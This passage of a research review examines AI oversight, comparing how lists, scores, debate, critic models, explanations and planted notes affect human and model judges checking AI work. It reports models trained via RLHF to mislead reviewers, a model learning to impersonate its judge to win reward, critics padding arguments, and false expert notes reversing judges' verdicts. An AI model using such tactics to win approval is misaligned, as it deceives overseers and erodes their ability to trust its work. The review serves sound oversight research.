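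Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, used lists of candidates rather than pairs of faces. They took surveillance pictures from two real investigations and found three lookalikes online for each, all presumably innocent. The 149 participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the person in the picture, then chose one or answered "none of them".

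For one picture, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with 98 as looking most like the culprit, at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But they picked the three about equally often. For the other picture, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as already in prison when the crime took place, and one as a Coast Guard veteran. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions and 26% chose the man in prison, who could not have committed the crime.

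That last figure suggests that many participants were not reading closely, and only 14% passed the attention check as planned. Other problems also make the two tasks harder to compare. The candidate with the score of 98 always came first, so order could explain part of the effect on the ratings. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the biography task were Black, while most participants were white. The experiment therefore can't show that a criminal record sways people more than a score does.

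The clearest result, which doesn't depend on either comparison, is that 74% of participants picked somebody in the score task and 57% did so in the biography task, even though the correct answer was always "none of them". These errors are hard to attribute to unusually good lookalikes, because the candidates did not resemble the culprits very closely.

### Position on a fingerprint list

Fingerprint examiners work with similar lists. An automated fingerprint identification system compares a print from a crime scene with a database and ranks the closest matches. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists in total, each with 15 prints, as part of their normal casework. They moved the matching print up or down the list.

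The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down. The examiners were professionals doing their usual work, so the experiment is better evidence about real reviewers than the studies with volunteers.

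Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, offer a simple explanation. If examiners find 95% of their matches at the top of the list, they may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. This is a sensible way to save time, and on an ordinary list the rank is good evidence. But treating the examiner's identification and the software's ranking as two separate findings counts the ranking twice, because the examiner has already used it.

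Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police are considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list, but that the effects need more research. Shuffling should remove the influence of rank, but it will not make the candidates easier to tell apart. White's participants got half their answers wrong with shuffled lists.

### Lists that usually contain the right answer

A shortlist can also make people more accurate, and in some tasks they do best when they have to choose from it. The evidence comes from *prediction sets*, lists that contain the right answer with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual way of building them, called conformal prediction.

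Suppose a program labels photographs of animals and gives every possible label a score. The developers run it on a separate set of photographs whose right labels they know, and record the right label's score each time. They then set a cut-off that 95% of those scores reach. For a new photograph, the program lists every label that reaches the cut-off, which might be one label for a clear picture of a zebra and dozens for a blurred bird. The list will contain the right label about 95% of the time, provided the new photographs come from the same source as the ones used to set the cut-off. This figure is an average across photographs, so the lists for hard ones may contain the right label less often.

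De Toni and colleagues describe a large experiment by Straitouri and others that compared two ways of using such lists. Some participants had to choose a label from the list, while others could choose any of the 16 possible labels. The second group did worse. They sometimes found the right label when it was not on the list, but they more often chose a wrong label when the right one was on the list.

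Whether this happens depends heavily on how often the list includes the right label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the right label is listed, people who are free to choose any label go outside the list 8% of the time, and that in half of those cases they would have been right if they had stayed with the list. When the right label is missing, they find it 40% of the time. The pattern is general and doesn't depend on these exact numbers.

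| How often the list contains the right label | Correct answers gained by restricting the choice, per 1,000 | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38 | 20 |
| 80% | 32 | 80 |

With these numbers, restricting people helps only if the list is right more than about 91% of the time.

The list that makes people most accurate may leave out the most likely answer. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, three labels have 40%, 35% and 25% chances of being correct. The person is very bad at recognising the first label and often mistakes the other two for it, but never confuses those two with each other. The person is right 49% of the time when shown all three labels and 60% of the time when shown only the second and third. However, with the shorter list, the person is always wrong when the first label is the correct answer.

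### Images unlike the training data

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, let people choose outside the list and included images that the program had not been prepared for. They recruited 600 people to label 16 images each, with 1,000 labels to choose from. Four were ordinary photographs, and the researchers had distorted the other twelve with heavy blur or artificial snow and frost. Participants saw no suggestions, the program's single best guess, its ten best guesses with their probabilities, or a prediction set.

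On ordinary images, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than people shown the computer's best guess or its ten best guesses, and were sometimes less accurate. On distorted images, the sets had some advantage, especially when they were short.

The contents of the lists probably explain much of this. For the 20 hardest distorted images, the ten best guesses included the right label 8 times, while the prediction sets included it 18 times because they were very long, averaging about 60 labels. For the 20 hardest ordinary images, the ten best guesses included the right label 19 times and the sets 18 times, so readers of the longer lists had more labels to search through without a better chance of finding the right one.

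The 95% guarantee does not apply to distorted images, because the researchers set the cut-off using ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues say that when they tried other selections of distorted images, the sets contained the right label about 80% of the time, so the selection used in the experiment was somewhat favourable. They did not test what would happen if people had to choose from the list. The invented example above suggests that, at 80%, requiring people to do so could do more harm than good.

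### When people need to be able to reject a list

The results of the face experiments and the prediction-set experiments are consistent once we account for how often the list contained the right answer. In Straitouri's experiment it usually did, so choosing an answer outside the list was usually a mistake. In the face experiments the list contained the right answer half the time or never, and the common mistake was to pick someone when nobody matched. If White's participants had not been able to answer "absent", they would have been wrong on every list without a match.

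When people must pick one candidate from a list, their pick may be accurate, but it is no evidence of whether the list includes the right candidate, because they would pick one either way. It can only help decide among the candidates listed.

A "none" option can provide useful evidence even when people use it too rarely, as they did in Yuen's lineups. Students answered "no match" to 41% of the lineups without the culprit and 13% of those with the culprit, so this answer was about three times as likely when the culprit was missing. Picking somebody was much weaker evidence that the culprit was present. It was only about 1.5 times as likely when the culprit was there, because students so often picked somebody when the culprit was missing.

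Showing ranks or scores makes the reviewer's agreement less independent, as in the anchoring model. They help most when the right answer is usually at the top of the list, but do the most harm on the unusual list where it isn't.

Suppose the coding agent offers the reviewer three patches for the payment bug, and the company finds that for 95% of past bugs, at least one of the agent's three patches was sound. Requiring reviewers to choose one of the three might well produce more sound patches overall than letting them write their own. But the 95% figure might not hold for a bug unlike the earlier ones, and whenever all three patches were faulty, a reviewer would have to approve one even after noticing the faults.

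## Experiments on debate and on a single AI adviser

If all three of the coding agent's patches are faulty, a second AI that has read them could warn the reviewer. Experiments comparing debate with consultancy measure how much a second AI helps the judge reach the right verdict.

### Judges who could not read the source

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role. The debaters, mostly competitive debaters from New York University, read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments and the short passages the debaters quoted. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story from the judges, but used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

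| Who argued | Who judged | Judge right with one adviser | Judge right with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Language models | People | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | Language models | 54% | 76% |

The single adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. Model judges with one adviser barely beat that score. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy (a single adviser), possibly because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

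With a human adviser, 52% of errors occurred because the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote what the adviser left out. The most common cause of error in debates, at 46%, was the honest debater missing an argument or a passage, which better debaters would do less often.

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. This is much like the search for approval in the retry example. Greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate with one adviser but more accurate with two debaters, because in a debate the extra effort helped the side with the right answer more.

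Debate may have helped in these experiments partly by giving judges text they couldn't see, rather than by helping them reason. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared tasks with and without a hidden article, using only models as judges. When the article was hidden, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but judges that could read the article did best. On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, weak judges gained little or nothing from debate over answering alone.

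### When the adviser chooses its own answer

To study open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, Kenton and colleagues selected the consultancies where the model had been assigned the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement was close to 1, and their agreement was almost no evidence that the adviser was right. When a second model argued for the other answer, judges did slightly worse if the adviser was right and much better if it was wrong.

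Persuasion may not fully explain why the judges did poorly on the adviser's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so a weaker judge would struggle with them anyway. The second model also had to oppose the first even when the first was right. A reviewer would probably prefer a critic that objects only when it finds a fault.

### A critic that is free to agree

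Elasky and colleagues tested a critic of this kind. The critic and the proposer, which wrote the solution, were built on the same model and argued for two rounds. The critic was told that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct, so objecting to everything was a poor strategy. For comparison, other judges saw the same kind of solution with only the proposer's defence.

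Every judge was a language model weaker than the proposer. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic could help only by finding faults in material the judge already had. The tasks were 976 programming problems, whose solutions hidden tests could check, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

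The main measure was macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two. It penalises rubber-stamping. On the first pairing in the table below, a judge who approved everything would be right 74% of the time but score only about 42 out of 100 on macro-F1. The figures in the last two columns are approximations calculated from the published error rates. Each column gives the figure with the proposer alone, then with the critic.

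| Proposer and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Wrong solutions approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 61%, 33% | 1.6, 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 49%, 22% | 2.0, 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 70%, 47% | 1.4, 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 42%, 42% | 2.2, 2.3 |
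| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 38%, 43% | 2.2, 2.1 |

On the first three pairings, the critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. The share of right solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed, so the strength of an approval as evidence that a solution was right grew by a factor of roughly 1.5 to more than 2. The critic had no such effect on the other two pairings.

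On the puzzles, judges were more accurate overall when they saw the proposer's own defence than when they saw only the solution, because they rejected fewer right solutions. But they also approved more wrong ones. With Opus, accuracy rose by nearly seven percentage points while the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from about 1.6 to 1.4. A company that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would count the defence as an improvement, even though it made each approval weaker evidence that the solution was right.

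The gain from debate also depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the first pairing's judge simpler instructions, the gain halved to 7.3 points. When they replaced the judge with a model as large as the proposer, it shrank to 3.3, and with both changes it was no longer significant. The judge's score with a critic stayed between 83 and 85 throughout, while its score with the proposer alone rose from 69 to 82. The critic therefore seems to make up for a weak or badly instructed judge.

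Adding another AI does not by itself help the judge. In a preliminary test on two of the programming pairings, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two proposers, each defending its own solution. This made no significant difference on one pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points on the other. The second proposer argued for approving its own solution but did not look for faults in the first. The rounds of rebuttal also added little. On the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems.

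### Whether the judge checks what the critic found

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful critic. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. On the two pairings without a gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. It is not enough for the model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true on all five pairings, including those two.

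The second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' written decisions and record whether each judge had done any checking of its own, such as working through the code or building a counterexample. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited from debate had done their own checking at least 88% of the time with the proposer alone and at least 91% with the critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so 82% of the time with the proposer alone but only 31% with the critic, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Both had begun to summarise the discussion instead of examining the solution.

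This measures rubber-stamping directly, because it records whether the judge did anything that could have led to a different verdict. Suppose an auditor already knows that the critic agreed with a solution. If the judge just repeats the critic's view, the judge will approve the solution whether it is right or wrong, and the auditor learns nothing new from the approval. The auditor may not be able to detect this from the overall likelihood ratio. The gpt-oss judge's approvals had about the same likelihood ratio with and without the critic, but far fewer of them rested on the judge's own work when the critic was present.

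In one programming problem, the solution printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge then wrote a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case, and approved the solution with 99% confidence. By contrast, in a problem about building trees, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had approved a faulty program after retracing only the examples in the problem. Once the critic explained why some requests were impossible, the judge made up its own impossible request, traced the program on it and found the error.

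The first example shows that the measure can mislead, since a judge can produce something that looks like verification without verifying anything. No person has checked Claude's scoring of the decisions. The experiment also can't show whether either condition matters without the other, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed on the same two.

Even a judge that verifies may add little to the critic. On the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within about three points of the critic's. The Gemini critic wrongly endorsed 8.3% of all solutions, and the Gemini judge wrongly approved the same percentage. If both made these mistakes on the same solutions, the judge caught none of the critic's wrong endorsements. Breaking down the judge's verdicts by the critic's verdict would show whether this happened. When the critic endorsed a wrong solution, it had usually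 accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. This risk may be greater when the critic and proposer are the same model.

### People as judges, alone and in groups

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The human data consist of 507 judgements from five experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. The judges had no source to consult, and the debaters had no hidden document to quote.

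Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate result is encouraging but less secure than it looks. Judging by the percentages, there were 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, and the difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so judges who didn't know the answer would have moved back towards 50% just by guessing again, which could account for about half the improvement.

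An earlier experiment with human judges had a similar result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with one AI adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. Among people who began with mainstream beliefs, those who were wrong both before and after the session became more confident about twice as often with the adviser as with debate.

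Carro and colleagues then combined the judgements of several people. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and a vote weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the study, but they come from regrouping judgements made in the other experiments. Voting amplifies its members' existing tendency, so it did worse than individuals when most of them were wrong and better once most were right. After the debate, the same people were right about 61% of the time individually, so voting improved on the average judge by only one to four points.

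Discussing a debate in small groups did not improve accuracy further. People were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% of the time after talking it over. Judgements that they rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence were right more often, 74% of the time, so a company could send the less confident ones for another check.

Model judges gave mixed results on the same topics. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most panels of models didn't do much better. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference, and forcing panels of identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When one model in such a panel disagreed with the rest, it gave up a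 correct answer more often than a wrong one.

Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, when the seven judges on a panel came from a mix of five models. This fits with Kohli's finding that judges who share errors provide far fewer independent votes than there are judges. The comparison with people is imperfect, however, because the researchers had instructed the models on these panels to hold true or false beliefs, so a model that keeps its false belief after a debate may just be following instructions. Even so, these results are a reason for caution about applying Elasky's findings to human reviewers, since all of Elasky's judges were models.

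### Answers trained to win approval

In the experiments so far, the judge's verdict did not affect how the AI was trained, but developers often train models on such verdicts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the original model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The original model may then learn to give correct answers or answers that only seem correct.

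*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured which of the two happened by comparing people's verdicts on answers from the same model before and after training. These judges could see the source. They had three minutes and the whole passage for reading questions, and ten minutes for programming problems, where they could run the code on tests of their own.

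Training the model made people approve more of its answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, people approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval, reached if people approved every right answer, therefore fell from 2.4 to 1.5. People had the passage in front of them, but with three minutes to read several thousand words, they probably relied heavily on the model's account of it.

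On the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because human reviewers mostly wrote simple tests. After training, the model produced programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed on harder inputs, and its code was less readable. The reviewers' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. The models were small and the time limits short, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But someone who looks at the payment patch for ten minutes and runs an obvious test is working much as those reviewers did.

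Model judges can fail even more completely. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the ones it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct never exceeded about 20%. On Zhou's figures, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance (how many times as likely the model was to accept a correct answer as a wrong one) fell from about 1.5 to 1.07. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that models can easily learn to exploit model judges of mathematics during training.

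Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Zhou required models from three different developers to all accept an answer, and they still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. However, the judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, so it had a reliable answer to compare. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks the judge can't do, where it would have no such answer.

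Zhou had also prevented the model from reasoning step by step, so most of its answers were wrong. When the model could reason normally, most of its answers were right and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller.

### Training the critic as well

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could stop a model from learning to exploit its judge on competition mathematics. RLAIF is like RLHF except that an AI supplies the feedback. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw the question and the solution and stayed fixed during training. In one version, the trained model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the other, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution.

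Without a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (1 means perfect judgement, 0 means none) fell steadily during training. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the model kept most of what it had learned. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the later collapse is the greater benefit, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

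The model trained without a critic learned crude tricks, such as impersonating the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the model submitted two solutions for the judge to compare, it learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it submitted one.

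In early debate runs, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because long criticism swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited its criticism to 150 words, which also restricts how well it can explain a subtle error. They think that without some such limit, training with debate would probably lead the critic to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the model was no better than no critic, so a critic that works on a model's current answers may stop working once the model trains against it.

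A rebuttal from the model became useful when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge stayed accurate longest when the model could answer the critic. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the model could correct them in a rebuttal. Elasky found that rebuttals made little difference, but Elasky's models were not training against the judge.

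Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. A judge could then learn almost nothing from the fact that the critic objected and had to examine the objection itself.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. A company could therefore have a critic that reliably spots faulty patches and still see little improvement in what its reviewers approve.

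## Experiments on how explanations, omissions and wording move the judge

The wording of a critic's objection can affect whether a reviewer acts on it. Some experiments keep the answer fixed and change only what comes with it, such as the style of the arguments, the explanation or which facts are left out. A persuasive presentation may lower the judge's threshold for approving an answer, which would make each approval weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

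### Rhetoric in debates judged by people

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one written debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the original mystery had suspected most. The researchers rewrote only one side's arguments, using four techniques: anchoring the judge on earlier information, arguing at greater length, adding logical fallacies, and adding professional-sounding jargon.

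On average, rewriting an argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards its side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the true and false sides equally often, so the shift reflected style rather than truth. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so that technique changed more than the style.

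The researchers also screened each altered debate with six language models, regenerating it until at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6-point figure therefore probably overestimates the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. But a selector that tests several versions on a model before showing one to a person would be screening in much the same way.

A shift of this size matters most when the judge is weak. Suppose a judge picks the right side 60% of the time, giving the verdict a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If only the dishonest debater uses the rhetoric and it raises their win rate by 8.6 points, the judge is right 51.4% of the time and the ratio falls to about 1.06. If both debaters use it, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of a debate.

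The judges in this experiment were weak, averaging about 52% accuracy. They were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of speaking order. However, the honest debater always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the gap may instead come from a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories.

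Only 30% of people correctly identified the altered side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called an argument biased because they had already rejected it. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

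### Explanations and quoted evidence

When people check a single AI's answer, an explanation can make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, quoted passages, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence score, and different groups saw different parts of this output. The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, because people working alone did better on these than the AI, which was right about 60% of the time.

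Without assistance, people gave the right verdict on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and on 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Seeing the search results and quoted passages raised the first figure to 79.3% but did not significantly change the second, which was 64.0%. This was the only kind of assistance that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. With it, people were about 2.2 times as likely to agree with the AI when it was right as when it was wrong, up from about 1.9 times without assistance.

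Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly lowered it on those the AI had misjudged. The two effects roughly offset each other. Assuming overall accuracy did not change, people accepted nearly 60% of the AI's errors, and the likelihood ratio of their agreement fell to about 1.5. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. With the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy on misjudged sentences was not statistically significant.

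Another group saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on either, but they did no better than people without assistance, perhaps because they ignored both.

The AI still selected the quotations. They may have been safe because the fact-checker was trying to find the truth, and a search that ended in a wrong verdict could still turn up useful passages. Jain and colleagues did not test a selector that optimised for approval and quoted only passages in its favour.

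The benefit also disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with its confidence score made people significantly less accurate. A company that tested its review screen on new reviewers could therefore choose a design that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

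### Researching an answer one has already seen

A reviewer can also look for evidence independently, but may already favour an answer by then. In the larger of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, gave another probability, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI tools. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

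Doing their own research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the AI was right, so their searches provided some independent evidence. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. The later participants earned $15 for every right answer, and they also became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

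Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A web page that supports one minor claim in the AI's explanation may make a person more confident in the whole answer. Alternatively, the AI may have got certain questions wrong because the material online is misleading, in which case an unbiased searcher would make the same mistakes.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw the AI's answers. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved people's scores towards the AI's own, although ten people are too few to be sure. Checking how often those ten gave the same wrong answers as the AI would help to distinguish confirmation bias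 from misleading sources.

Half of the 106 also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, and experts judged that only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In the smaller experiment, 192 people questioned a chatbot about similar problems. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This fits with Jain's experiment, where people who saw opposing fact-checks did not over-rely on either verdict.

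Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. When the experiment was repeated, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8, so cross-examining the model may not explain the gain. People could have done well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models improve.

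The reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Bowman's reading-comprehension questions didn't show this pattern, so the strategy may not explain the gain there.

### Model judges shown a longer account of checking

Model judges can react to an explanation in the opposite way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models 19 restaurant-choice tasks. In one task, an assistant had to recommend an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommendation either met every requirement or failed exactly one. The judge also saw customer reviews, one of which always revealed any violation.

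The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work. The assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, or a longer description of checking each requirement. In the most elaborate version, it also claimed to have re-examined the requirement that a bad recommendation violated.

The judges rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations with no account and 100% with the longest accounts, and they nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But three of the five judges also rejected many more good recommendations as the account got longer. The next table shows the share of good recommendations that each judge rejected with no account and with the most elaborate one.

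| Judge | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58%, then 96% | 25%, then 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53%, then 75% | 26%, then 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37%, then 58% | 5%, then 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26%, then 30% and 37% | Little change |

Much of the problem came from poor labelling. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, the judges gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections, and adding the names eliminated that complaint. The remaining rejections still rose with the length of the account. A detailed list of checks gives a suspicious judge more claims to find unproven, and in about half of these rejections the judge's reason was that no review confirmed that the restaurant met some requirement.

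The judges had become stricter but no less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. With unnamed reviews and no account, they approved 61% of good recommendations and 1.4% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of about 44. With a detailed account, they approved 40% of the good ones and none of the bad ones. Their approval was therefore at least as strong evidence that a recommendation was good, but they gave it much less often. Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra strictness is worthwhile only if missing an error is about 15 times as bad as rejecting a good recommendation.

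This experiment tests framing, which changes how the judge's material is described, and not concealment, which keeps material from the judge. The models still used a review that complained about an $80 meal when an account falsely claimed the restaurant was affordable. Chen and colleagues cannot say what would have happened without that review. If the reviewer of the payment patch has the log of the second charge, the agent's claim to have tested dropped connections may do little harm, but if the agent has left that log out, a careful reading of everything else may not reveal the fault.

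### Model judges told what to conclude

A misleading statement can sway a model judge even when the judge can see the evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four model judges the full record of another agent's work and tools to check the result, for example by running code or querying a database. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict. Across five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had first got right.

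In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but after reading the note it still failed the work. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence that supported the note.

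So asking a judge to investigate more may not help. The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps, while the other two did so less often. The extra steps may not have caused the reversals, because harder cases may both take more steps and have verdicts that are easier to overturn.

Brown's judges were swayed by a false statement and Chen's were not, probably because the statements came from different sources. In Chen's experiment, the claim came from the assistant under review, and the instructions warned that this assistant was sometimes wrong. In Brown's, it came in a note that cited an expert as having already settled the question. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. But within Brown's experiments, a note had more influence when it cited an expert rather than an earlier AI judge, and when it used "definitely"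 rather than "might".

A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut one Claude judge's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced how often the note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%.

A true statement can mislead. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models check whether documents were out of date, using amendment records with some links missing. The models caught fewer outdated documents even when the wording was limited to the true statement that the record listed no replacement, and even though they were given both documents.

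### Model judges looking for missing facts

Model judges are much worse at noticing missing information than wrong information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by taking accurate notes of medical consultations and either removing one fact or adding or changing something. Each judge saw the full transcript of the consultation, so it could have found the missing fact by comparing the note with the transcript.

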